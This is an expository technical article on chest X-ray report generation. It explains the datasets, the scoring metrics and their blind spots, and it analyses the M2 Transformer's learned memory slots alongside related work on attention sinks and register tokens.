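# Chest X-ray report generation with memory-augmented transformers, and how far the reports can be trusted

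## The task, the training data and how generated reports are scored

Chest X-ray report generation is the automatic writing of the report that a radiologist would otherwise dictate from one or more chest X-rays. Most programs that do this since 2020 use the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and one family of them adds a learned memory to it. That family began with the M2 Transformer, a network for captioning photographs, which Stanford researchers adapted to chest X-rays in 2020 and 2021. The reports read fluently, but it is harder to tell whether they are correct, because the training reports consist largely of stock sentences and the usual scores count the words that a generated report shares with the radiologist's.

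### The X-ray and its report

Chest radiography is the most common medical imaging examination in the world. Doctors use it to look for heart and lung disease and to check the position of pacemakers, catheters and tubes. Radiologists are scarce in many places. In 2015, Rwanda had 11 for 12 million people and Liberia had two, according to *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). Even in hospitals with radiologists, an emergency physician often reads the image first and a radiologist checks it later.

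An examination, or study, usually contains a frontal and a lateral (side) image. For the standard frontal view, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front (posteroanterior, or PA). Patients too ill to stand are imaged with a portable machine, and the beam passes from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP), which makes the heart look larger than it is. The lateral view shows areas that the heart and diaphragm hide on the frontal view.

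Radiology reports have no universal format, but *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (Sloan, Clatworthy and colleagues, 2024) summarises European guidance that a report should include the reason for the referral, the technique, the findings and the impression. The findings section describes what the radiologist sees, both normal and abnormal. The impression briefly summarises what matters most for treatment. Most generators learn to write only the findings.

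PubAnnotation's *IU_X-Ray@kenkim2*, an online copy of reports from Indiana, includes a short example. The patient was referred for shortness of breath, and there is no earlier image for comparison. The whole findings section reads: "The lungs are clear and hyperinflated. Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax." (A pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall.) The impression repeats the one abnormality, the hyperinflated lungs.

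Much of that text could belong to almost any patient. In another copy of the Indiana reports, on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, the reports for three of the first few dozen patients share three identical sentences in a row, ending with "There are no focal areas of consolidation". Hospitals encourage this repetition with templates, and radiologists deliberately list what is absent. In *Generating Radiology Reports via Memory-driven Transformer*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2020) call the reports "highly patternized" and present R2Gen, a model they built to exploit those patterns.

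Many of the studies are also normal. *Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval*, by Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues, reports that two annotators at the US National Library of Medicine marked 2,314 of the 3,955 Indiana reports as abnormal, which leaves 1,641, or 41%, as normal. For the larger Boston collection, the only count comes from a labelling program, which put about a third of the studies under "No Finding". This figure is rough, because a study can be labelled "No Finding" even if it shows tubes or a pacemaker, and because a radiologist who labelled 687 of the reports by hand agreed with only 38% of the program's "No Finding" labels. That sample contained more disease than usual, though, which made the program look worse. On either count, a program that wrote the same normal report for every patient would be right about many of them, and its report would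 share many sentences with the reports of the rest.

### MIMIC-CXR and IU X-Ray

Most of the research has relied on two public collections of paired images and reports. Of the articles that Sloan and colleagues reviewed, 50 used IU X-Ray and 45 used MIMIC-CXR.

Johnson and colleagues built MIMIC-CXR by identifying patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016, then collecting all the hospital's chest X-rays and reports for those patients from those years. The dataset contains 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 people, about three and a half studies each. Access is free, but researchers must complete a course on human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) still describes it as the largest available dataset for classifying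 chest X-rays.

All of the training data comes from one hospital, and the reports follow that hospital's templates and habits of phrase. The images have the faults of daily practice, such as crooked positioning, missing anatomy and black boxes where software has covered possible patient details. While dictating, the radiologists had a summary of the patient's condition and could compare the new X-ray with earlier ones. A generator usually receives only the new image, so some of the text it is trained to reproduce depends on information it doesn't have.

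Findings are more common in the official test set than in the training set, which matters for reading published results. The test set holds 3,269 studies from only 293 patients, all of whom had at least one report in the hand-labelled sample, which favoured disease. As a result, 89.1% of test studies have some finding, against 76.5% in training (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*). R2Gen's developers found that test reports are also longer, averaging 66 words against 53 in training. A model that defaults to describing normal findings therefore does worse on this test than it would on the hospital's usual patients.

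IU X-Ray, also known as Open-i after the National Library of Medicine's search engine, is much smaller. Demner-Fushman, Kohli and colleagues gathered 3,996 reports and 8,121 images from hospitals in the Indiana Network for Patient Care (*Preparing a collection of radiology examinations for distribution and retrieval*, 2016). The version in general use has 3,955 reports and 7,470 images. It is popular largely because anyone can download it. It covers only outpatients, so it has few of the portable images and central lines that are common on hospital wards. Each patient has only one examination, so the dataset doesn't show how patients change over time. It has no official test set, and many researchers adopted R2Gen's split, which leaves 790 reports for testing. That is few enough that scores vary noticeably by chance.

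The software that removed names from the Indiana reports replaced suspect text, including ordinary words, with a row of Xs, so many reports open with "Normal chest x-XXXX". A model trained on the raw text learns to write the Xs as well.

### From image to text

The standard generator is an encoder-decoder network, in which the encoder turns the image into lists of numbers and the decoder turns those numbers into text.

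Report generation starts with a convolutional network, in which layers of small learned filters slide across the image and respond to edges, textures and, in later layers, larger shapes. For example, *RATCHET* (Hou, Kaissis and colleagues, 2021) shrinks each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and its convolutional network converts the result to a 7 by 7 grid with 1,024 numbers per cell. Flattening the grid gives a sequence of 49 vectors, one for each region of the image, which the transformer can process the way it processes words in a sentence.

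Next, in most designs, a transformer encoder relates the regions to one another. (RATCHET omits this step and passes the 49 vectors straight to the decoder.) A pale patch at the base of the left lung means more if the right side lacks one, and the encoder gives every region's vector a chance to take in such context. It does so by attention. Three learned matrices turn each region's vector into a query, a key and a value. With all queries stacked as the rows of a matrix $Q$, all keys in $K$ and all values in $V$, the operation is

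$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. In words: take one region's query and multiply it with every region's key, number by number, adding up the products. The sum is a score that is high where query and key point the same way. Divide the scores by $\sqrt{d}$. The softmax function then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which produces positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The region's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights.

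Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The raw scores are sums over the vectors' $d$ entries, and their spread grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. With keys of 64 numbers, two raw scores could easily differ by eight, which would make one weight about 3,000 times the other. A transformer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins their outputs.

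The decoder starts from a marker that opens the text and writes the report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it applies attention twice. In self-attention, the position being filled can draw on the words already written but not on later ones. In cross-attention, the query comes from the text and the keys and values come from the image regions, so the word "heart" can draw on the region where the heart lies. A last layer assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the decoder again, until the decoder produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, which is 128 tokens in RATCHET. Many programs keep several promising partial texts at once (R2Gen keeps three) and return the one with the highest overall probability. Memory-augmented models change this process by either adding keys and values that don't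 come from any image region or carrying a store of information from one written word to the next.

### Training on the radiologist's words

For an image $I$ and a reference report with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the network defines the probability of the whole report as a product over its tokens, and training lowers the negative logarithm of that product, the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},I)$$

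A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.3.

The terms after the bar are the radiologist's own tokens. In this method, called teacher forcing, the decoder receives the true text so far at every position, whatever it would have written itself. Training is fast because the network can process all positions of a report at once. But when the trained model generates a report, there is no true text, and the decoder has to continue from its own output. Suppose it writes "there is a" where the radiologist wrote "there is no". In training, the decoder would still receive "no" at the next step, but in use the "a" stays, and the most likely continuation is an abnormality, perhaps "small pleural effusion", whatever the image shows. The model has had no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, a problem called exposure bias. One remedy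 is reinforcement learning, which scores complete reports that the model has written.

The loss also weights all tokens equally. In a 53-word report, the "no" that determines a diagnosis is one term of the sum and counts only as much as "the". Because "no" follows "there is" so often in the training reports, a model can predict it well from the preceding words, with little use of the image.

### Scores that compare wording

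To score a generator, researchers run it on the test images and compare each generated report with the reference report. A reference report might contain the sentence "there is no pleural effusion", meaning that no fluid has collected in the space between the lung and the chest wall. A generated report with "there is pleural effusion" would then be false, but one with "the pleural spaces are clear" would be correct. The second wording appears in the reports of two of the first few dozen Indiana patients in the Hugging Face copy.

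BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures what fraction of the generated text's word sequences also occur in the reference. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, set out the formula that most captioning work follows:

$$\text{BLEU}_N=b\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_n\right)$$

Here $P_n$ is the fraction of $n$-word sequences in the generated text that match the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so extra repetitions of a correct word do not raise the score. The factor $b$ penalises generated texts that are shorter than the reference. For a reference of $r$ words and a generated text of $c$ words, it equals 1 if $c \ge r$ and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise. BLEU-1 uses only single words, and BLEU-4 combines sequences of one to four words.

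| Generated sentence | Single words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is pleural effusion (false) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| the pleural spaces are clear (correct) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0.20 | 0 |

The false sentence scores slightly lower because of its length, but its meaning doesn't affect its score. BLEU-4 is zero for both sentences because neither shares four consecutive words with the reference, which is why Chen and colleagues warn against using it on single sentences. Over whole reports the zeros disappear, but BLEU-4 still doesn't measure whether the meaning is correct. If a generated report repeats a 50-word reference exactly but drops one "no" in the middle, its BLEU-4 is still about 0.95.

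BLEU also gives low scores to correct text that is worded differently from the reference. In the COCO test, human captions for photographs scored a BLEU-4 of only 0.22 against five other people's captions, and 0.47 against forty. Each X-ray in these collections has only one reference report. Papers often report two related scores alongside BLEU. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and METEOR also counts synonyms and shared word stems as matches.

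CIDEr weights word sequences by how informative they are. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) reasoned in *CIDEr* that a phrase common to the descriptions of all images reveals little about any one of them. Each sequence's weight therefore combines its frequency in the text with $\log(M/m)$, where $M$ is the number of images and $m$ is the number whose references contain the sequence. The weights form a vector for each text, and the score is the cosine similarity between the generated and reference vectors, averaged over sequence lengths of one to four words. CIDEr-D, the version in general use, also guards against padded or repetitive text. It caps the credit for each sequence at its weight in the reference, multiplies by $e^{-\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$ for a length difference of $\Delta$ words with $\sigma=6$, and scales the result by ten.

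The weighting helps in radiology because stock sentences about clear lungs add little to the score. But it also gives little weight to "no", which is among the most common words. If "no" occurs in 90% of reference reports, its weight factor is $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.1, against 4.6 for a word that occurs in 1%. The length term suits captions of about ten words but penalizes reports heavily. A generated report 12 words longer than its reference keeps only 14% of its score, even if everything in it is true.

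BERTScore drops the demand for identical words. It runs both texts through BERT, a language model that gives each token a vector depending on the surrounding sentence. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, define recall by pairing every reference token with the most similar generated token and averaging the similarities, and precision by doing the same in the other direction. For a reference of $r$ tokens and a generated text of $c$, with $s_{ij}$ as the cosine similarity between the vectors of reference token $i$ and generated token $j$, the formulas are:

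$$R=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\max_{j}s_{ij},\qquad P=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\max_{i}s_{ij},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Zhang and colleagues motivate BERTScore with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", and BERTScore is meant to avoid this mistake. It should likewise rate "the pleural spaces are clear" as closer to its reference. It is much less reliable at penalising the false sentence, because all four words have an identical match in the reference and only the reference's "no" lacks one. Omitting "no" also changes the vectors of the neighbouring words, but the definition of BERTScore does not guarantee a large change. Zhang and colleagues validated the score on translations and photograph captions, where a missing "no" is rarely the main risk.

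### Scores that compare findings

A different approach extracts the medical statements from both reports and compares them. The best-known extractor is the CheXpert labeller, which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote to label 224,316 X-rays from Stanford (*CheXpert*, 2019). It covers 14 observations: 12 abnormalities, such as pleural effusion, pneumonia and fracture, plus "Support Devices" and "No Finding".

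The labeller applies rules in three stages. It first searches the text for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain from the grammar around it. It checks for uncertainty before negation, because otherwise the word "exclude" would make "cannot exclude pneumothorax" count as negative. Finally, it merges the mentions into one label per observation. Any positive mention makes the label positive, and an observation that the report never mentions stays blank.

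Clinical F1 measures how well these labels agree. Precision is the share of findings in the generated reports that also appear in the reference reports, so fabricated findings lower it. Recall is the share of findings in the reference reports that also appear in the generated ones, so missed findings lower it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$. In the example, the false sentence gets a positive label for effusion where the reference has a negative one, which lowers precision. The correct paraphrase gets a negative label, or a blank if no phrase on the list fits it. Neither label lowers the score, because only positive labels count as findings. The paraphrase is correctly left unpenalized, but a report that never mentioned the pleura would go unpenalized too.

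Two clinical F1 scores are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. Some papers use all 14 observations, while others use five: atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), edema and pleural effusion. Uncertain labels may or may not be counted as positive. The score may also be a micro-average, which pools all observations and so gives common ones more weight, or a macro-average, which calculates F1 for each observation and then weights them all equally.

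The labels contain errors. On 1,000 Stanford reports, Irvin and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.95 for detecting mentions, 0.90 for negations and 0.77 for uncertainty. On the 687 hand-labelled Boston reports, F1 was 0.94 for negation of pleural effusion, but 0.47 for uncertain pneumonia and 0.46 for any mention of an enlarged mediastinum (the region between the lungs). A clinical F1 on MIMIC-CXR is therefore more reliable for effusion than for some of the other observations in the same average. Report-generation papers also commonly run the labeller on findings sections, although Irvin and colleagues designed it for impression sections.

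*CheXbert*, by Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), replaces the rules with a learned model. They took a BERT model already trained on biomedical text and trained it first on the output of a rule-based labeller, then on a small set of expert labels, which they enlarged by translating reports into another language and back. It beat the best earlier rule-based labeller by a statistically significant margin. Such custom training is no longer necessary, because general large language models can now extract accurate labels from reports given only suitable instructions (Flanders, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation in the Era of Large Language Models*). Researchers still need a fixed labeller to compare their results with older ones.

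The 14 labels cannot record where a finding is or how large it is, so "small left effusion" and "large right effusion" get the same label. RadGraph F1 addresses this by using RadGraph, a model that marks each anatomical term and each observation in a report, tags the observations as present, absent or uncertain, and links related terms. For example, it records that an effusion is *located at* the pleura and that "small" *modifies* the effusion. RadGraph F1 is the average of one F1 for the terms and another for the links. A term matches only if its words and tag are the same in both reports, and a link matches only if the terms at both ends match.

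In the effusion example, RadGraph F1 still scores the false sentence slightly above the correct paraphrase. The reference contains two terms, "pleural" and an absent "effusion". The false sentence contains "pleural" and a present "effusion", so one of its two terms matches and its F1 for terms is 0.5. The correct paraphrase contains "pleural", "spaces" and "clear", of which only "pleural" matches, so its F1 is 0.4. Neither sentence has a matching link. RadGraph F1 penalises the reversed diagnosis, which BLEU-1 hardly does, but it also penalises the paraphrase for using different words. Several groups have tested how closely scores of this kind agree with radiologists' error counts.

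All of these scores treat the reference report as correct, and none uses the image. Sloan and colleagues cite a discrepancy rate of 3–5% for radiology reports and expressions of uncertainty in 35% of them. If a generator correctly describes a fracture that the radiologist missed, clinical F1 counts the fracture as a fabricated finding.

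## The M2 Transformer: attention with learned memory slots

Cornia, Stefanini and colleagues (2019), in *Meshed-Memory Transformer for Image Captioning*, built the M2 Transformer by changing the standard encoder-decoder network in two ways. They gave the encoder's attention extra keys and values that do not come from the image, and they let the decoder read the output of every encoder layer instead of only the last. The name "M2", short for "meshed memory", covers both changes. Either change works without the other, and in the published tests, reading every encoder layer contributed much more than the memory did.

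### What self-attention leaves out

In an ordinary encoder, attention can only compare and average the regions of the current image. Cornia and colleagues object that this leaves no room for knowledge about what usually goes together. They argue that it is hard to infer "player" or "game" just from the similarity between a region with a man and a region with a basketball. Radiologists make this kind of inference too, for example when an enlarged heart and fluid at the bases of both lungs together suggest heart failure.

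The objection holds for the attention operation, but less so for the whole network. Every encoder layer also has a feed-forward part, which transforms each region's vector separately, using the same learned weights for every image. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that such a layer has almost the form of a memory. Its first matrix compares the incoming vector with a set of learned patterns, and its second adds a learned vector for each pattern that matches. A plain transformer therefore already has somewhere to store the link between eggs, toast and breakfast. M2's slots put such knowledge in a new place, inside the attention average, where the slots and the image regions share the weight.

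### Extra keys and values

Memory-augmented attention keeps the attention formula and lengthens two of its inputs:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{mem}}(X)=\text{Attention}(W_qX,\,K,\,V),\qquad K=[W_kX,\,M_k],\qquad V=[W_vX,\,M_v]$$

$X$ holds the vectors of the image regions, and $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are the usual learned matrices. The square brackets mean that the rows of $M_k$ go below the projected keys and the rows of $M_v$ below the projected values. Each row of $M_k$ and the matching row of $M_v$ form one memory slot. Every attention head in every encoder layer has its own $M_k$ and $M_v$. They start out random, are trained by gradient descent like all other weights, and stay fixed after training.

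The queries still come only from the image, so the memory slots have no output of their own. If 49 regions go into the layer, 49 vectors come out.

Each memory slot is a pair of vectors, 64 numbers for the key and 64 for the value, and holds no patient records or images. The slots are identical for every image, and only the weight that a region's query gives to each slot varies. Barraco, Sarto and colleagues (2023), from the laboratory that built M2, wrote in *With a Little Help from your own Past* that the slots "do not really act as a 'memory' of past training items". Each training step averages over a batch of examples, so the slots tend to store what helps across the whole training set and lose what is peculiar to one case.

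### One query worked through

Suppose we score a query against two image regions, A and B, and possibly one memory slot. The scores below are invented and already divided by $\sqrt{d}$.

| Score of A | Score of B | Score of slot | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | no slot | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0 | −1 | no slot | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
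| 0 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.77 |

Without a memory slot, the softmax weights depend only on the differences between the region scores. Two regions that match the query poorly (scores of 0 and −1) get the same weights as two that match it well (2 and 1). The slot adds a fixed point of comparison, so the weights also depend on how high the region scores are. Memory gets 0.31 of the weight when the regions match well and 0.77 when they match poorly.

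The slot does not change the balance between the regions, since A still has 2.7 times the weight of B in every row. This is true in general. Let $a_i$ be the weights that ordinary attention would give to the region values $v_i$, let $b_j$ be the weights that the slot values $u_j$ would get if there were only slots, and let $m$ be the total weight on memory. The output for one query is then

$$(1-m)\sum_i a_iv_i+m\sum_j b_ju_j$$

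The first sum is ordinary attention, and the second contains only learned vectors. With 40 slots per head, $m$ can easily be large. Cornia and colleagues used at most 50 regions per photograph. If all the keys had the same score, memory would get 44% of the weight with 50 regions and 80% with ten.

The formula suggests that if a query about the base of the left lung has no good match in a chest X-ray, most of the attention output comes from the learned memory vectors. These reflect the training set as a whole, and most training reports describe no effusion there. This learned prior could outweigh weak image evidence and help to hide a faint finding, but it could equally stop the network from overinterpreting noise.

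This is an inference from the formula, and it needs testing on a trained network, for instance by counting missed findings with and without slots. One reason for caution is that the attention output is not the whole output of the layer. A residual connection adds the region's original vector back in before normalization:

$$Z=\text{LayerNorm}\big(X+\mathcal{M}_{\text{mem}}(X)\big)$$

The image features thus continue to the next layer even if memory gets 0.77 of the attention. A slot's effect also depends on the length of its value vector, because a large weight on a vector near zero contributes almost nothing. To show which regions contributed to a word in a caption, Cornia and colleagues used Integrated Gradients rather than attention weights, because a region affects the output through many non-linear steps. Integrated Gradients estimates each input's contribution to the output from the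 network's gradients.

### The meshed decoder

In a standard transformer, the decoder's cross-attention reads only the last encoder layer. Cornia and colleagues reasoned that earlier layers capture simpler relationships between regions and later ones more complex relationships, and that a caption may need both. Their meshed decoder therefore runs cross-attention once for each of the $N$ encoder layers and adds up the results:

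$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{mesh}}(\tilde{\mathcal{X}},Y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\odot C(\tilde X^i,Y),\qquad \alpha_i=\sigma\big(W_i\,[Y,\,C(\tilde X^i,Y)]+b_i\big)$$

$Y$ holds the decoder's vectors for the text so far, $\tilde X^i$ is the output of encoder layer $i$, and $\tilde{\mathcal{X}}$ is the set of all these outputs. $C$ is ordinary cross-attention, and $\odot$ is multiplication element by element.

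The gate $\alpha_i$ controls how much of each result gets through. To calculate it, the network joins the text vector to the cross-attention result, multiplies the combined vector by a learned matrix $W_i$, adds a learned bias $b_i$ and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. For example, an input of 2 gives a gate of 0.88, and an input of −2 gives 0.12. Each of the vector's 512 numbers has its own gate, and the gates change with each word because the text vector is part of their input. Finally, the network divides the sum of the gated results by $\sqrt{N}$ to limit its size.

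Sigmoid gates do not have to add up to one, as softmax weights do, so the decoder can draw fully on two layers at once or on none. When Cornia and colleagues tried softmax gates instead, the captions scored about a point lower.

The final model has three encoder and three decoder layers, vectors of width 512, eight attention heads and 40 memory vectors. With three layers on each side, it runs nine cross-attentions for every word. An object detector supplies the image regions as vectors of 2,048 numbers. The memory slots are only in the encoder, whereas R2Gen has its memory in the decoder and rewrites it after each word.

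### Which change raised the scores

Cornia and colleagues tested the model on COCO, which has more than 120,000 photographs with five human captions each, and used 5,000 of the photographs as the test set. They trained first with cross-entropy and then with reinforcement learning that used CIDEr-D as the reward. The scores below were taken after the second stage, so they measure the quantity that the networks had just been trained to increase. Captioning papers print CIDEr multiplied by 100, so 131.2 means 1.312 on the scale described earlier.

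| What the decoder reads | Memory vectors | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Last encoder layer (six-layer transformer) | none | 121.8 |
| Last encoder layer (three-layer transformer) | none | 123.6 |
| Matching encoder layer only (one-to-one) | none | 128.4 |
| Matching encoder layer only (one-to-one) | 40 | 129.2 |
| All encoder layers, sigmoid gates | none | 129.4 |
| All encoder layers, softmax gates | 40 | 130.3 |
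| All encoder layers, sigmoid gates | 40 | 131.2 |

The full model beats the three-layer transformer by 7.6 points. The meshed connections alone add 5.8 points, and memory adds the other 1.8. Even the one-to-one version, in which each decoder layer attends only to the corresponding encoder layer, gains 4.8 points without memory.

The paper's text describes the effect of memory as around 1 point in both settings. That fits the one-to-one version, where the difference is 0.8, but not the full model. The text also attributes the whole rise from 123.6 to 129.2 to one-to-one connections, although the model that scored 129.2 also has memory.

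A further experiment makes the benefit of memory look fragile. With 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 memory vectors, the full model scored 129.4, 129.9, 131.2, 129.6 and 128.9. Only 40 vectors raised the score by more than half a point, and 80 did worse than none. Cornia and colleagues report one score for each setting, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain at 40 is chance. The row for 40 also matches the main test results on every measure, which suggests that they compared the settings on the test photographs. Picking the best of five settings on the test set makes the winner look better than it would on new images.

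The published example captions don't show whether the memory helps, either. For a photograph of eggs and toast, the plain transformer wrote "A group of food on a plate" and M2 wrote "A plate of breakfast food with eggs and toast". The memory was meant to support this inference from eggs and toast to breakfast, but the better caption could also come from M2's different connections.

In 2019 the score of 131.2 was the best for a single model on this test, 1.4 points ahead of the previous record. Better image features have since erased most of the design's advantage. Barraco and colleagues retrained M2 and a plain transformer on features from CLIP, a network trained on a very large set of captioned images. Both models scored 127.8 after cross-entropy training alone, and after reinforcement learning M2 scored 141.2 and the plain transformer 140.3. The features made an even bigger difference on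 nocaps, a test with many objects that the COCO captions never mention. The original M2 had scored 64.5 there, compared with 54.7 for a plain transformer, while a plain transformer with CLIP features reached 90.9.

Barraco and colleagues also put learned slots into the decoder, but this had practically no effect. The score was 127.8 without slots, 127.9 with 64, and 127.6 with 1,024. They then tried a different kind of memory. During training, they saved the keys and values that the network had computed for recent examples and grouped the keys into 1,024 clusters. They used each cluster's centre as a memory key and a blend of nearby values as its memory value, which raised the cross-entropy score to 131.5. These vectors are also the same for every test image, but they summarize real activations instead of starting from random numbers.

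The same study includes a rare check on whether memory leads a network to mention objects that aren't there. On a version of COCO designed for this purpose, 4.3% of the clustered-memory model's captions named an absent object, against 4.6% of the plain transformer's, so this kind of memory did not make the problem worse. But the test didn't cover M2's learned slots, and the result may not carry over to X-rays, because everyday photographs contain few objects as faint as a small effusion.

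### Earlier memory vectors in language models

Five months before M2, *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019) had used the same formula to add learned keys and values to the attention of a language model, but its purpose was to remove the feed-forward layers. Leaving out two bias terms, such a layer computes $U\,\text{ReLU}(Vx)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Replacing the ReLU with a softmax gives attention with the rows of $V$ as keys and the columns of $U$ as values. Sukhbaatar and colleagues moved these keys and values into the self-attention layer and deleted the feed-forward layer.

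Their network used 1,024 or 2,048 persistent vectors per layer. It performed poorly without any, as expected of a network with neither memory nor feed-forward layers. A version with the vectors and 114 million parameters predicted Wikipedia text as well as a transformer with 209 million parameters.

M2 keeps its feed-forward layers and adds only 40 slots per head. Across eight heads and three layers, the slots contain about 123,000 parameters. Three feed-forward layers of the usual size, with an inner width four times the outer one, would contain about 6.3 million. The slots therefore add few parameters to a network that already stores general knowledge elsewhere, which may be why removing them lowers performance so little.

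In a comparison directly relevant to the worked example above, Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave the text and the persistent vectors separate softmaxes, so that the two no longer competed for weight, and the predictions got worse. Reserving half the heads for memory and half for text also did badly. So in their setting, it helped to let learned vectors take weight from the input.

Other researchers soon tried the idea in speech recognition. *DFSMN-SAN with Persistent Memory Model for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) describes two versions. One uses separate learned keys and values, as M2 does. The other is simpler and appends learned vectors to the layer's input, then derives both keys and values from them.

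### Register tokens and attention sinks

Four years later, a version of the simpler arrangement appeared in vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported that large, well-trained vision transformers make a few patch vectors about ten times as long as the rest. In the paper's main example, about 2% of patches had these long vectors, and most of them were in uniform background.

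The outliers had lost much of their local information. A simple classifier identified an ordinary patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8%. But the outliers contained more information about the image as a whole. A classifier given a single patch vector identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy if the vector was an outlier and 17.1% if it was not. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was using redundant patches as scratch space.

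Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, at the input and discarded them at the end. This removed the outliers from the patches. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, but they settled on four. With registers, one network's score for finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4.

A register, like an M2 slot, starts out the same for every image. But a register is a full token with its own query, so it gathers information from the patches and changes from layer to layer. An M2 slot has no query, and the image cannot alter it.

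A related effect occurs in language models, many of which give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 210 studies of sinks. One widely discussed explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so an attention head has to assign all its weight even when no token is relevant. In this account, heads learn to put the weight on a token with a value vector close to zero, which leaves the other tokens almost unchanged.

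Under this explanation, the weight of 0.77 on the slot in the worked example may add no prior knowledge. If the slot's value vector is zero, the weight only shrinks the contribution from the image regions to 0.23 of its normal size. The slot could therefore either supply general knowledge when the image evidence is weak or reduce the head's output when that output isn't useful, and the attention weights would be the same in both cases.

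In language models, a learned slot can draw attention even when it adds nothing to the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested this in small models of about 60 million parameters. In the standard model, 18% of heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. When each head got a learned key with its value fixed at zero, 73% of heads gave that much attention to the new slot and none gave that much to the first token. The two models predicted text about equally well, with losses of 3.73 and 3.72. With larger fixed values, attention returned to the first token, presumably because the models could not easily cancel out what the slot added.

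Su and colleagues describe an even simpler fix, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. This is equivalent to adding a memory slot whose score and value are both zero. The change cut the share of attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) tests the formula closest to M2's. Its experiments gave each head of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, one learned key and one learned value, which is in effect M2's attention with a single slot. The model performed no better than the standard version, but it did not produce the extremely large internal numbers that the standard version produces at a few tokens. The standard version had apparently been using those tokens to build a constant term, which the slot made unnecessary.

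These results come from language models, which write text from left to right, while M2's encoder compares a few dozen image regions in no fixed order. M2's slot values were also free to take any size. Retraining M2 with $M_v$ fixed at zero would show which explanation is right. If the score stayed at 131.2, the slots' usefulness would not depend on stored knowledge about breakfasts or basketball. Deleting the slots from the trained model would be a poor substitute, because in the 2024 language-model experiments, removing a learned sink token after training badly hurt performance, even though models trained without one did just as well.

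### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on registers has mostly tested whether their content matters. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* replaced all register vectors with their averages over 10,000 images, and image classification accuracy barely changed (from 86.3% to 86.2% in one large network). *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) later reached a similar conclusion. Setting registers to zero does great damage, but mainly because the network was never trained with such vectors. It needs plausible values in the registers, but the exact values for each image matter little.

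According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026), registers mainly stabilize the network. Averaging out one of the four registers in DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, did little harm. Averaging out more brought back the outliers in the attention maps, and disrupting the registers strongly caused the same general failure whatever the image showed. If so, a network can depend heavily on a learned vector that contains no knowledge of any particular object.

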